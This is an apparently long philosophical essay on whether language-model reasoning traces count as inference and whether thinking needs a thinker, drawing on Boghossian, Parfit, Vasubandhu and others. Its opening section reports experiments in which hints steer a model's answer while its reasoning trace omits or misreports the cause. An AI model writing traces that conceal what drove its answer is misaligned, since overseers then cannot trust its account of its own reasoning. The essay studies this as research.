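With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. The larger models also showed such effects in several tests. A trace influenced by the hint might, for example, discuss the strengths of B at length and leave out those of C. Its sentences would then help produce the answer B without revealing why the model had favored B.

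The results depended on the kind of hint. When data attached to the question gave away the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, and in the 32-billion-parameter model the trace even made the hinted answer less likely. Zaman and Srivastava also found that when a model wrote more traces for the same question, at least one was much more likely to mention the professor. For one model, the chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces. They take this as a sign that single traces are incomplete. The model could instead be faithful only occasionally, but then we would expect the same rise for every kind of hint, and the small models showed almost none for the less conspicuous ones.

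Hints may also make traces less useful to the model than they normally are. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares responses to questions with and without a hint to the answer. Responses without a hint usually contained at least one step that durably changed the expected outcome by 0.1 or more, but most responses with a hint contained no such step. A model that has been told the answer has less need to work it out, so experiments with hints can't establish how often traces contribute nothing to the answer when there is no hint.

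### What the experiments imply about who infers

If the content of the steps plays no part in producing the answer, then neither the text nor the character infers anything through them. The maze model found a path even when it wrote out a search of the wrong maze, so no one found the path by following that search. This is consistent with the model having inferred the path without writing the inference down, or having done something that shouldn't be called inference, such as retrieving a similar path from its training.

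If the content of the written steps helps produce the answer, the conclusion depends on the premises through the text. Suppose a researcher changes the second sentence of the parcel trace from "It did not arrive by Thursday" to "It arrived on Wednesday", and the model no longer concludes that the parcel wasn't sent on Monday. The original sentence was then functioning partly as a premise. That still doesn't make anyone a reasoner, because any device whose output varies with its input in a logical pattern shows the same kind of dependence.

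| Finding | Does the content do any work? | Effect on the no-reasoner view |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens help on some tasks | No | Rules out the text and the character as reasoners there, but the model may infer unseen |
| Swapped maze traces work as well as correct ones (Valmeekam and colleagues) | No, in models trained on swapped traces | Supports the cautionary version; leaves the eliminative version undecided |
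| Many steps have almost no effect (Zhao and colleagues) | In some steps but not others | Supports the cautionary version; damages the claim that traces are only decoration |
| Answers settle early on easy questions and later on hard ones (Boppana and colleagues) | Little on easy questions, probably more on hard ones | Supports the cautionary version for easy questions; gives the subjectless-inference version a possible inference to point to on hard ones |
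| Plans and doubts steer what follows (Bogdan and colleagues) | Yes | Damages the claim that traces are only decoration; fits the subjectless-inference version and the view that the model reasons |
| Traces carry the effect of hints they omit (Zaman and Srivastava) | Yes, though they misreport the cause | Supports the cautionary version, but gives no support to the eliminative one |

These experiments support the cautionary version more than the other versions. It warns against taking a trace at face value, and almost every study found cases in which doing so would mislead a reader. It would lose support only if someone extended it to claim that the words in a trace never matter.

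The eliminative version is harder to test in this way, because its defenders can accept that a plan in sentence 12 changed the answer and still say that one piece of text caused another without anyone drawing a conclusion. But they can no longer say, at least for hard problems, that the steps merely have the shape of inference, if that means that changing what the steps were about would have made no difference to the answer.

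The same finding helps defenders of the subjectless-inference version, who need a real process that leads from premises to a conclusion. But it doesn't favor them over someone who thinks the model is the reasoner and uses the text as a notepad, because both expect the answer to change when someone alters the text.

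## What does inferring require, and must someone do it?

Even if the conclusion of the parcel trace depended on the written premises, that alone wouldn't make the process an inference. Philosophers have tried to work out what else inference requires, most of them with people in mind, and several of their theories are older than reasoning models. These theories bear on the first premise of the eliminative argument, that inference needs someone who infers.

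### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

The logician Gottlob Frege defined inferring as making a judgment because one is aware that other truths justify it. Valaris points out in *What Reasoning Might Be* that this definition is too strict as it stands. People also infer things from false premises and from premises that don't support the conclusion. For example, a customer who has misremembered the delivery times can still infer something about the parcel.

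In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes someone who wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. They know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so they conclude that the streets are wet. This takes almost no effort, but Boghossian considers it something the person does. Under his *taking condition*, whoever infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

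One argument for the condition is about a depressed person who often thinks "I am having so much fun" and then, as a result, "But there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second without being a reason for it. According to Boghossian, this is because the person doesn't take their own fun to support a conclusion about suffering.

The other main argument is about responsibility. Boghossian (2018) argues in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* that someone who infers makes the premises their reason for believing the conclusion. We can then assess whether the reason is good, and praise or criticize the person for relying on it. Digestion can also go well or badly, but we don't hold people directly responsible for it because they don't control it. Boghossian concludes that inferring must be a mental action, which a person performs with an aim and a view about how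 to achieve it.

This theory needs a subject, because taking requires someone to do it. The customer at the doormat qualifies, but the parcel trace doesn't. Boghossian explicitly excludes machines, saying that if one reasons badly, we might blame its designers, builders or users, but not the machine. He also excludes animals such as the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. The plover learns to stop doing this for animals that turn out to be harmless, but Boghossian doubts that it could have chosen to do otherwise.

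So the main reason models don't count as inferring is that they lack responsibility and control, not that anyone has looked for taking inside them and failed to find it. Taking would be hard to look for, since Boghossian thinks it is *tacit* in quick, everyday inferences. It guides what a person does without being conscious at the time, like the rules for unlocking a phone once they have become a habit. If so, the lack of any obvious sign of taking in a model is weak evidence that taking is absent.

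### Can a model supply the taking by writing "this follows"?

A model can't meet the condition just by stating in its trace that the premises support the conclusion. Lewis Carroll explained why in 1895. In his dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles asks the tortoise to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise agrees, and Achilles adds this to the premises. But the tortoise still hasn't accepted the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on forever.

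The same thing can happen with the parcel:

> If the parcel was sent on Monday, it arrived by Thursday. It did not arrive by Thursday. If both of those sentences are true, it was not sent on Monday.

Someone who has written all this down still has to infer the conclusion from the premises. Adding a fourth sentence about the first three wouldn't change that, and neither would any further premise.

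Taking the premises to support the conclusion therefore can't be one more premise, and a model that prints "this follows" has only added words to its input. The same is true of a customer who writes "this follows" on a notepad. In both cases, whether the writer infers the conclusion depends on how the writer gets to it from the earlier sentences.

The regress is also a problem for Boghossian, who has to explain how people come to take premises to support a conclusion. If they infer that the premises support it, they must also take the premises of that inference to support its conclusion. Boghossian answers that in basic cases we have a vivid intuition that the conclusion must be true whenever premises of that kind are true.

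It is harder to explain how the taking then leads to the conclusion. If a thinker has to combine "these premises support that conclusion" with the premises, they seem to need another inference. Boghossian compares the thinker to a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left. The intention guides the player's stroke, apparently without inference. But Smithies objects in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the player must also believe that the ball *is* coming to the left. The player goes from "if it comes to my left, I'll hit a backhand" and "it's coming to my left" to "I'll hit a backhand now", which looks just like an inference.

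Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian's earlier paper, agrees with him that treating the processes involved in inference as sub-personal wouldn't help as long as the taking condition stays in place. Wright concludes that philosophers should drop the condition.

### Inferring without taking

In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) also recommend dropping the condition. In their example, you are looking for your keys and think they are either in your bag or in your jacket. They aren't in your jacket, so you conclude that they must be in your bag. McHugh and Way accept that drawing this conclusion is something you do with an aim, but they deny that you need any thought about whether your premises support it.

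They distinguish *taking* premises to support a conclusion from *treating* them as if they did. People who walk across a frozen pond without considering how thick the ice is treat it as thick enough. Similarly, when you conclude that the keys are in your bag, you treat your premises as good support, and drawing that conclusion is defensible only if they are.

Defenders of the taking condition can point out that it would be odd to say, "My horoscope promised great things, so I'll pass the test, but my horoscope doesn't support that conclusion." If inferring involves taking your premises to support your conclusion, the speaker has contradicted themselves. McHugh and Way reply that the remark is odd because it's irrational to draw a conclusion from something you think doesn't support it. It is just as odd to say, "It's raining, but I have no reason to believe that." But this can't be because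 every belief comes with a further belief that there is a reason for it, since then anyone who believed one thing would have to believe infinitely many.

Boghossian also asks what "so" could signal, if not that the speaker takes the premises to justify the conclusion. McHugh and Way suggest that it may just signal that the speaker is inferring. On either view, neither the "So" in the parcel trace nor an "aha" can settle whether anyone is inferring.

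Smithies argues that the taking condition excludes too much. A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!" A dog in the same situation might fetch a ball. It's natural to say that both know who is at the door, and it's hard to see how they could know this without inferring it. But neither is likely to have a concept of support. Adults also make inferences without reflection. You might go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride because of the weather forecast, and wake up knowing that they will.

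These cases also weaken the argument from responsibility. We don't blame toddlers for acting on bad reasons, but they still act for reasons. Smithies concludes that creatures can infer without being responsible for their inferences. If so, we can't conclude that a model made no inference just because nobody blames it for a bad argument. Boghossian would then need another reason to deny that machines infer.

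Smithies doubts that taking explains the case of the depressed person. Suppose the person takes their own fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and this makes them think, by association, that they are the King of Spain. The person has all the thoughts, including the taking, but they are connected in the wrong way. Smithies borrows another example from the philosopher John Turri, in which a fault in someone's brain makes the belief that the lettuce has wilted cause the belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. Inference requires the right kind of causal connection between beliefs, and philosophers disagree about how to define that connection.

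Experiments that alter the steps of a trace don't settle this question either, because a step could cause an answer without the answer being inferred from it, just as the wilted lettuce led to the Patriots.

### Inferring without knowing why

Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, argues that people can make inferences even when they can't tell by reflecting what they based them on. For example, as you wait in line at the post office and listen to the clerk talk to another customer, it might strike you that the clerk is kind. You are responding to the clerk's tone of voice, facial expressions and way of handling packages, but you couldn't identify these as what you are responding to. Siegel counts this as an inference because your conclusion still rests on better or worse grounds.

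Valaris disagrees about a very similar case. Valaris doesn't think people infer anything when they judge someone's emotions from subtle cues in the face. A mistake would be more like an optical illusion than hasty reasoning, and it would be harsh to criticize someone for it. The disagreement is partly about whether inference has to be open to such criticism, and partly about how much control people have over these judgments.

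If Siegel is right, a model that follows a professor's hint without mentioning it might still be inferring, like the customer who can't say why the clerk seems kind.

Siegel thinks inferring requires more than one mental state following another. Suppose two people search three rooms for a passport and then come to believe that it isn't in the house. One forms the belief in response to what the search revealed, while the other's belief merely comes next. Siegel calls the second case "mental jogging", a term adapted from the philosopher John Broome. For Siegel, inferring is a distinctive way of responding to information that probably can't be explained in other psychological terms. That makes the theory hard to apply to the parcel trace. We would have to know whether the model responded to its premises in this way or only jogged from them to the conclusion, and Siegel doesn't offer a test that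 works without already assuming a mind.

Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, looks for a compromise, keeping the idea that inferring involves taking but suggesting that the taking can be unreflective. Melis draws on research on how humans and other animals reason.

### Rules built into a system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, set aside the question of what makes an inference justified and ask what kind of psychological process it is. They propose that a move from one mental state, A, to another, B, is a *bare inferential transition* if it meets three conditions:

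1. A and B are *discursive*. They have parts that fit together in a definite structure, as the words of a sentence do and the regions of a photograph don't.
2. A rule is built into the system, and A and B fit the rule because of their structure.
3. No other factor is responsible for the move from A to B.

For example, a mind might have a rule that takes it from "X is an adjective-noun" to "X is a noun". Given the thought that Bertha is a brown cow, it would produce the thought that Bertha is a cow. The rule would work the same way for red buses, since it depends on structure and logical words, not on what the thoughts are about.

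A rule is built in if the system would always follow it unless something interfered, such as a lapse of memory or a blow to the head. Nobody has to believe the rule or even represent it, so Carroll's regress doesn't start. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this explains most of what Boghossian wanted taking to explain.

Their evidence includes an experiment on unconscious deduction. Participants saw a sentence of the form "If p, then q" for 2.5 seconds. Then p appeared for 50 milliseconds, between other images that kept them from being aware of it. This made q easier for them to process. When the researchers flashed q instead, p didn't become easier to process. If p and q had merely been associated, we would expect some effect in both directions. The result fits a rule that leads from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q", but not from "q" back to "p".

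On this theory, the parcel trace came from an inference if a built-in rule took the model from structured representations of the two premises to a representation of the conclusion. The version about blicks is a useful test, because such a rule should work just as well on blicks as on parcels. But good results wouldn't be conclusive, since, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow, a system could regularly act in accordance with a rule that isn't built into it.

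It is uncertain whether language models have the right kind of representations. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, cite evidence that networks of this type don't use variable binding (keeping track of what each symbol in a rule stands for) and have only a limited ability to combine parts systematically. A defender of the model could reply that the sentences of the trace have all the necessary structure, and that the model reads them at every step. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions apply to mental states, and it is debatable whether text a model has written is part of its mind.

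The theory also requires a linking thought when the form of a step doesn't make it valid. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would count "The parcel was still in Madrid at noon, so it won't reach Oslo by one" as an inference only if the thinker also had a thought such as "If a parcel is in Madrid at noon, it won't reach Oslo by one." Without that thought, they would expect the step to be an association that merely feels like an inference. Much of what models write and people think might fall into this category.

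### The lioness and the giraffe

Cameron Buckner, who wrote *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* with Raphaël Millière, has proposed a theory of inference that doesn't need rules. Gottlieb and colleagues summarize it with an example about lions, which don't usually hunt giraffes because a kick can be deadly. The lions in one game reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick. When a lioness sees a giraffe there, she judges that the situation is similar to earlier safe hunts, and attacks. For Buckner, similarity judgments like this are the simplest form of inference. They develop out of association, with no sharp boundary between the two.

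A lioness can also infer badly. If a storm has left a layer of sand slightly too thin to trap the giraffe, and she can't see that it is, the giraffe kicks her in the head. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that she still made an inference.

Buckner's theory is more favorable to language models than the others. Critics such as Floridi and colleagues compare a model to a student who solves a problem by matching it to worked examples. On Buckner's view, such matching might be inference, provided the model really judges the new case to be like the old ones. But Buckner is mainly concerned with how animals choose actions based on their beliefs and desires, and the lioness can succeed or fail in her hunt. Extending the theory to a system that only continues a text about a parcel would require further argument.

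### Inference that no person performs

These critics of the taking condition drop the requirement that people who infer be aware of what they are doing, or have thoughts about whether their premises support their conclusion, but they still hold that somebody infers. McHugh and Way describe inference as something a person does. Smithies holds that the thinker, not just some system inside them, must represent the premises and conclusion, and suggests that this may require their contents to be accessible to consciousness. Siegel's customer doesn't know why the clerk seems kind, but the judgment is still the customer's, and it reflects well or badly on them.

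Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum come closer to giving that up as well. In a note, they leave open whether the thinker or only a subsystem follows a built-in rule. They lean toward saying that the thinker does the thinking even when it's involuntary, but their three conditions don't mention a thinker.

Human vision is the standard example of inference that no person performs. The image on the retina doesn't determine what is in front of the eye, since a small object nearby can cast the same image as a large one far away. The visual system has to settle on one interpretation. The nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz called this unconscious inference, and many psychologists still do. But as Gottlieb and colleagues note, nobody thinks that *we* make inferences whenever we see something. If any inference takes place, our early visual system performs it.

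If vision involves inference, then inference doesn't always need a person who infers, and the first premise of the eliminative argument looks false. But several of these philosophers would not accept the example. Boghossian grants that the visual system must make "inferences" in some important sense, but he puts the word in quotation marks and excludes them from the kind of inference that matters for judging whether someone is rational. Siegel also sets them aside. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say some processes in early perception follow rules but aren't genuine inferences, because the rules aren't logical.

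A defender of the eliminative version could therefore insist that "inference" means only what a person or other subject does. This would protect the first premise but leave a much weaker conclusion, that no inference *of that kind* took place when the model wrote the parcel trace. The model might still have contained a process that led from the premises to the conclusion because of their logical structure, and many people would want to know whether it did. To deny that it did, the defender would need evidence about how the model works.

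Vision doesn't prove the subjectless-inference version either. My visual system is part of me, and I can act on what it shows me or, if I suspect an illusion, ignore it. The example supports the possibility of inferences that no person *performs*, but they still take place in somebody. Whether thinking could occur in a process that belongs to no one is a separate question.

### Do language models only associate?

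Two recent arguments apply these ideas to language models directly. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that ChatGPT isn't a thinker. In Gottlieb and colleagues' reconstruction, the argument runs:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

"Rational" here means making correct inferences in most cases, and an inference is correct if the premises entail or support the conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang argue for (2) on the grounds that a model's premises would be about words, while its conclusions would be about the world. The fact that certain words often follow "It did not arrive by Thursday" is no evidence about when anyone sent a parcel. This argument relies on the disputed claim that a model could have beliefs only about tokens.

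Gottlieb and colleagues argue against (1). Stoljar and Zhang say that if someone's conclusions *never* followed from their evidence, it would be better to suppose that they weren't a thinker at all. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a math teacher who finds an incorrect inference in a student's homework doesn't decide that the student made no inference. Someone who is irrational in this sense still makes inferences, though bad ones, and inferring is a form of thinking. So an irrational model would be a thinker.

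But they don't believe that models infer, well or badly. They propose that if language models think, they probably only *associate*. They also don't assume that a model would have to be conscious to do this.

In an association, one thought sets off another because of a stored link between them, as "salt" might make someone think of "pepper". Reasons have little effect on such links. Gottlieb and colleagues quote the example of someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish. The smell will still make that person feel sick even after they learn that they vomited because the fish had been poisoned.

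Psychologists know of two ways to weaken an association. One is *extinction*, as when a dog that salivates at the sound of a bell hears the bell many times without getting any food. The other is *counterconditioning*, which attaches an opposite value to something, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. Gottlieb and colleagues turn this into a test:

1. If a transition between thoughts can be changed directly only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by giving reasons, it is probably an association.
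2. A language model's transitions can be changed directly only in those ways.
3. So a language model's transitions are probably associations.

They support (2) by going through the ways people change what a model does. Suppose a model has learned only the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that it always continues "sleep" with "furiously". If developers then train it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it will stop doing so. Gottlieb and colleagues call this extinction. They regard it as counterconditioning when human raters give low scores to replies such as "That's a stupid question". Developers can also make the choice of tokens more random, but this affects everything the model writes rather than targeting a particular transition.

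If the conclusion is right, there may have been someone thinking in the parcel trace but not reasoning. "Sent on Monday" and "did not arrive" would have called up "not sent" much as "salt" calls up "pepper". The eliminative version would then be right that no inference took place, but not because no one was there, since someone might have been. This also depends on rejecting Buckner's theory, on which some associations *are* inferences.

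### A counterexample in conversation

The hardest case for premise (2) is ordinary conversation. Suppose a model writes to a customer, "The parcel arrived by Thursday, so it was sent on Monday." The customer answers that a parcel sent on Tuesday might also have arrived by Thursday. The model then withdraws its conclusion and writes that it can't tell which day the parcel was sent. It looks as though the customer has changed the model's conclusion by giving it a reason.

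Gottlieb and colleagues answer cases like this by distinguishing a reason *for* doing something from the reason *why* someone does it. Vegetables are healthy, which is a reason to eat them, but a child may eat them only to please their parents. A fact can be the reason why you do something only if you believe it. If a model has lasting beliefs, they are presumably stored in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. So the model can't come to believe what the customer has told it, and that can't be the reason why it withdraws the conclusion.

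This assumes that believing something, even briefly, means storing it permanently. If the customer writes the counterexample on the whiteboard, the person whose memory resets every ten seconds can read it, see the point and write a correction. Nothing lasting has changed in the person's head, but it seems they could still have made the correction *because of* the counterexample. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgments as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs. If a model can have thoughts at all, it might make a passing judgment in its activations while its weights stay the same.

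They could point out that the correction doesn't last. If the customer opens a new conversation, the model may make the same mistake again. Most people differ from the model in this respect, but the difference is in memory. The test was supposed to be whether reasons can change a transition, not how long the change lasts.

The correction also doesn't resemble extinction or counterconditioning. Extinction normally takes many repetitions, but the customer gave one counterexample. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that learning within a conversation doesn't look much like association. For example, a model that reads "1 → 3, 2 → 5, 3 → 7" can continue with "4 → 9", which suggests it has picked up the rule of doubling and adding one.

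They then consider whether a message could influence a model rationally by redirecting its attention. Following Siegel's earlier work, they say that attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, so to tell whether the influence is rational, we would first have to know whether the model infers. They conclude that conversations don't improve our evidence about what kind of mind a model has. But if we can't tell whether a counterexample is a rational intervention until we know whether the model infers, they can't use (2) to show that it doesn't infer.

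A single successful correction is still weak evidence of inference. The model might have backed down whatever the customer's objection was. To find out, someone could give the same model a bad objection in a separate conversation, such as "But a parcel sent on Monday might have been blue." A model that responds to reasons should keep its conclusion in that case, or give it up for a better reason than the one offered. The customer could also ask whether a train left at nine, given that it gets in by noon if it leaves at nine, and did get in by noon. A model that has understood the counterexample shouldn't conclude that the train left at nine.

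Passing such tests would be strong evidence that the model has more than a fixed link between "arrived by Thursday" and "sent on Monday". It would also fit Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's description of inference as responsive to reasons. But it wouldn't satisfy Boghossian, who would still ask whether anyone could hold the model responsible for the conclusion it had just withdrawn.

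## Can there be thinking without a thinker?

Even if something in the production of the parcel trace responded to reasons, defenders of the subjectless-inference version would still have to show that it neither was a reasoner nor belonged to one. Philosophers were arguing about whether there can be thought without a thinker long before there were computers. Their arguments were about human minds, and the European debate mostly goes back to Descartes.

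### "It thinks", as we say "it rains"

Descartes wanted to find something he couldn't doubt. He settled on "I am thinking, therefore I exist", because doubting is a kind of thinking, and he couldn't doubt without existing.

Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century German physicist who filled notebooks with short remarks, objected that Descartes had claimed too much. He wrote that we know only of our sensations, representations and thoughts, and should therefore say "it thinks" as we say "it lightnings". That phrase is normal in German and works like the English "it rains", where "it" doesn't refer to anything that does the raining.

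Lichtenberg, whom people usually cite for thinking without a thinker, may not have believed in it. He didn't want people to stop saying "I", and in the translation quoted by the blog post *lichtenberg waste books* (2025), he adds that to postulate the I "is a practical necessity". In *Lichtenberg's Point*, Hennig argues that he meant we are often the passive subject of our thoughts, which come to us without our doing anything, and not that thoughts might have no subject.

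David Hume had reached a more radical view by looking inward. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he reported that whenever he looked for himself he found only perceptions, such as heat, cold, love or hatred, and never anything that had them. He concluded that perceptions could exist without anything to support them. His failure to find a self doesn't establish this, because whatever does the looking might never be among the things it finds, just as a camera doesn't appear in its own photographs.

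In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche argued that we believe in a thinker because we are used to grammar in which every verb has a subject. We call thinking an activity, assume that every activity needs someone who acts, and conclude that someone must be there. He thought even "it thinks" went too far, because the "it" already adds something to the process.

Grammar is a poor guide to whether thinking requires a thinker. Parfit (1999) points out in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* that "thundering" seems to imply a thunderer as much as "seeing" implies a seer, but that doesn't show that thunder has a thunderer. This doesn't help Nietzsche much either, because "It rains" and "I walk" both have grammatical subjects, and in the second case someone really is walking. We still have to find out whether "I think" is more like "It rains" or "I walk".

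Many philosophers are sure that thinking resembles walking. In *The Cogito*, McGinn is sympathetic to a reply that goes back to Gottlob Frege, on which a thought always has a bearer and there are no "free-floating" thoughts. One argument for this is that a thought is a state or a change, and changes have to happen *in* something. Parfit doubts the general principle, since a bang can occur without anything that banged. He adds that even if the principle is true, a brain would satisfy it, and we needn't suppose that the brain is the thinker. Similarly, we can accept that the computation behind the parcel trace took place in computer chips without saying that the chips worked out when the parcel was sent.

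### Williams's objection

Bernard Williams, in a 1978 book on Descartes, raised a different problem for Lichtenberg. Suppose these two reports are true:

(T1) It is thought: P.

(T2) It is thought: Q.

Does this one follow?

(T3) It is thought: P and Q.

It doesn't, because T3 reports a further thought, which might not have occurred even if the first two did. Let P be the rule about parcels sent on Monday, and Q the report that this parcel did not arrive by Thursday. A clerk at the depot might think P while a customer at home thinks Q, without anyone ever thinking both together.

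In Williams's word, thoughts can be "separate", and an impersonal description needs some way of saying when they are. Otherwise, he argues, it runs into trouble with pairs like this:

(T4) It is thought: it is not doubted whether Q.

(T5) It is doubted whether Q.

If the doubt in T5 occurs somewhere else entirely, Williams thinks it shouldn't make the thought in T4 false. The obvious repair is to add a word to the thought, so that T4 becomes "It is thought: it is not doubted *here* whether Q." But "here" achieves nothing alone. "It is raining here" and "It is not raining here" still seem to contradict each other until we learn that one speaker is in Oslo and the other in Madrid. So we have to put the place into the report itself:

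(T10) It is thought at place A: it is not doubted here whether Q.

Thoughts don't literally have places in the way showers of rain do, so "place A" must stand for something else. The natural candidate is a person's name:

(T11) A thinks: I am not doubting whether Q.

The impersonal description has now become a personal one. But Williams left open whether something less than a thinker could serve as the "place". He concluded more firmly that something other than the thoughts themselves has to determine which of them belong together.

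In *The Impersonal Formulation of the Cogito*, Davies answers that there is no real problem with T4 and T5. If there is a doubt about Q anywhere, the thought that Q is not doubted is false. We would need to restrict that thought to one thinker only if it were already about one thinker.

Davies also replies to the argument about T3, and this reply matters more for inference. People often fail to put together things they know. A customer may remember the delivery rule, see the empty doormat and never connect the two. T1 and T2 are then both true of the same person, but T3 is still false. So T3 wouldn't follow even if both reports named the same thinker, which means the reason it fails to follow can't simply be that they leave out who is thinking.

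Davies leaves part of Williams's case standing. An account of inference has to explain how a customer who connects the rule with the doormat differs from one who doesn't, and a list of the thoughts that occurred won't explain this. The dispute over Descartes has also continued. Christopher Peacocke argues in *Descartes Defended* (2012) that a version of Lichtenberg's objection survives Williams's discussion but also fails, and that Descartes was entitled to conclude that he existed.

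### Parfit's impersonal lives

Derek Parfit took up the possibility Williams had left open. In a 1984 book, he proposed replacing "at place A" with a phrase such as "in the life that now depends directly on body A". This phrase would still rely on the idea of a person if we could explain what one life is only by saying that it belongs to one person. Parfit therefore looked for relations between experiences that don't presuppose a person.

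Parfit's main example is *quasi-memory*. An apparent memory of an experience is an accurate quasi-memory if someone had the experience and the apparent memory causally depends on it in the right way. The person who has the memory need not be the person who had the experience. Ordinary memories qualify, and so would a memory that surgeons had somehow copied from one brain to another. Parfit thought that the unity of a life consists of many overlapping connections of this kind, along with others such as the connection between an intention and the later act. He concluded that we could describe our lives completely without saying that anyone lived them.

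In the 1999 paper, Parfit imagines beings who always talk like that. They have bodies, thoughts and experiences much like ours, but no concept of a person. They use names to refer to sequences of events. Where we would say that Tenzing climbed Everest, they say that in Tenzing there was a climbing of Everest. Instead of "I saw the fire", one of them says, "This included a seeing of the fire." One who was expecting a parcel and found none on the doormat might think, "This includes a seeing of no parcel, so the parcel was not sent on Monday."

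Three philosophers have given Parfit quite different answers.

Quassim Cassam objects that we can't fully describe a thought containing "I" without saying whom it is about, which implies that this person exists. Parfit accepts this and withdraws his claim that an impersonal description of our lives could be complete. He doesn't think it shows that people are anything over and above their bodies and experiences. To describe the thought "That is my audio system", we must likewise mention the audio system, but it consists only of components that work together.

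In *Reductionism and the first person* (1997), a reply to Parfit, John McDowell doubts that we can make sense of thinking that simply happens, as rain does, without anyone who thinks. On Parfit's reading, McDowell also suggests that nobody could understand what experiences are without the concept of a subject. Even if the imagined beings' way of thinking made sense, McDowell adds, they would be badly wrong about their own experiences, because experiences are episodes in someone's life. Parfit replies that they would lack a true belief without having any false ones. People with no concept of a river could still think correctly about water that flows continuously along a certain course, though they would never say that there are rivers.

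In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes someone the same subject over time, but holds that we still have practical reasons to regard ourselves as one agent. You have only one body to act with, so you have to settle on one thing to do, whatever different motives you have. This is close to what Lichtenberg said about postulating the I. A trace is faintly similar, since the model may write out two possible answers but has to finish with one. Finishing with one answer can't be enough to make something an agent, though, because a pocket calculator does that too.

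Parfit believed that people exist and have their thoughts, but he denied that a person is a separate thing in addition to a brain, a body and a series of events. He was interested in impersonal descriptions, but he didn't use them to argue that there are thoughts without thinkers. Anyone who wants to cite him in support of the subjectless-inference version has to add a step he didn't take, from "the thinker is nothing extra" to "there is no thinker".

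### Thoughts without an owner in Buddhist philosophy

Buddhist philosophers in India developed a similar view more than a thousand years before Hume. *Vasubandhu on the First Person* (Das, 2023) explains the theory of Vasubandhu, who lived in the fourth or fifth century. Vasubandhu held that a person is a stream of very brief physical and mental events, each caused by earlier ones. He quotes the Buddha as teaching that actions exist and have results, but that "no agent is apprehended" who drops one set of these events at death and takes up another at rebirth.

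Das reconstructs Vasubandhu's argument as one from lack of evidence. We have no reason to believe in a thing unless we are directly aware of it or can infer it from what we observe. We can infer that people have senses, for example, because blind and deaf people lack something that others have. But when we look inward, we find only feelings, thoughts and the like. And according to Vasubandhu, nothing we observe requires a self in addition to the stream.

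Vasubandhu also had an answer to Nietzsche's problem about verbs. Grammarians objected to the Buddhist phrase for "arising in dependence on something", because a thing would have to exist before it arose in order to depend on anything. Vasubandhu replied that the arising isn't distinct from the thing that arises. The wording separates an agent from an action, but they needn't be separate in the world. The phrase means only that when one thing is present, another comes about.

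Vasubandhu can accept all this and still say that there is someone there, because he distinguishes what exists fundamentally from what exists by convention. A pot can be broken into pieces, so it isn't one of the basic constituents of reality. People who say "The pot exists" are still telling the truth, because talking about pots is useful and reflects how the basic constituents are arranged. The word "self" works in the same way and refers to the stream. Das contrasts this with the view of other Buddhists, such as Nāgārjuna, that the word doesn't refer even to the stream. Vasubandhu could therefore agree that the customer at the doormat inferred something, but he would add that the customer doesn't fundamentally exist.

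The Nyaya philosophers, of a rival Indian school, thought a stream couldn't do what a self does. According to the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *The Nyāya School of Indian Philosophy*, one of them, Uddyotakara, regarded Nyaya as the science of self-knowledge, with reasoning as its main tool. His argument appears in Kamlashila and Jha, *Tattva Sangraha Vol 1*, a translation of a Buddhist work that sets out its opponents' doctrines. Devadatta, a stock character in Sanskrit examples, has cognitions of a color, a taste, a smell and a touch, and afterwards recalls all four as "mine". Uddyotakara concludes that the four cognitions, besides their separate causes, must have one cause in common, which Nyaya takes to be the self.

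Uddyotakara supports the argument with a comparison. Several men agree to throw clothes to a dancing girl when she glances. Each man has his own cognition, but the same glance causes all of these cognitions.

The comparison seems to me to help the Buddhists as much as Nyaya. A glance and an agreement coordinate the men, and there is no additional man who sees through all their eyes. They have a common cause that isn't a common thinker. Vasubandhu could say something similar about Devadatta: the four cognitions belong to one causal stream and jointly produce a later memory in which all four appear. When an opponent asks why "I" never picks out someone else's body, Vasubandhu gives this kind of answer, saying that there is no connection between that body and this awareness.

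Uddyotakara is still right that something has to combine the four cognitions. If one man saw the color of a mango and another tasted it, neither could recall both as his own. The two schools disagree about whether what combines them has to be a lasting self or can be another brief event in the stream.

### The parcel premises in three traces

An inference like the one about the parcel needs at least two thoughts to come together. Suppose someone opens three separate conversations with the same model. The first trace contains only the rule that if the parcel was sent on Monday, it arrived by Thursday. The second contains only the statement that the parcel did not arrive by Thursday. The third begins, "So it was not sent on Monday."

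Anyone who read the three traces together could check that the conclusion follows from the premises. But nothing inferred it from them. Neither premise was in the model's input when it wrote the third trace, so the conclusion was at best a lucky guess.

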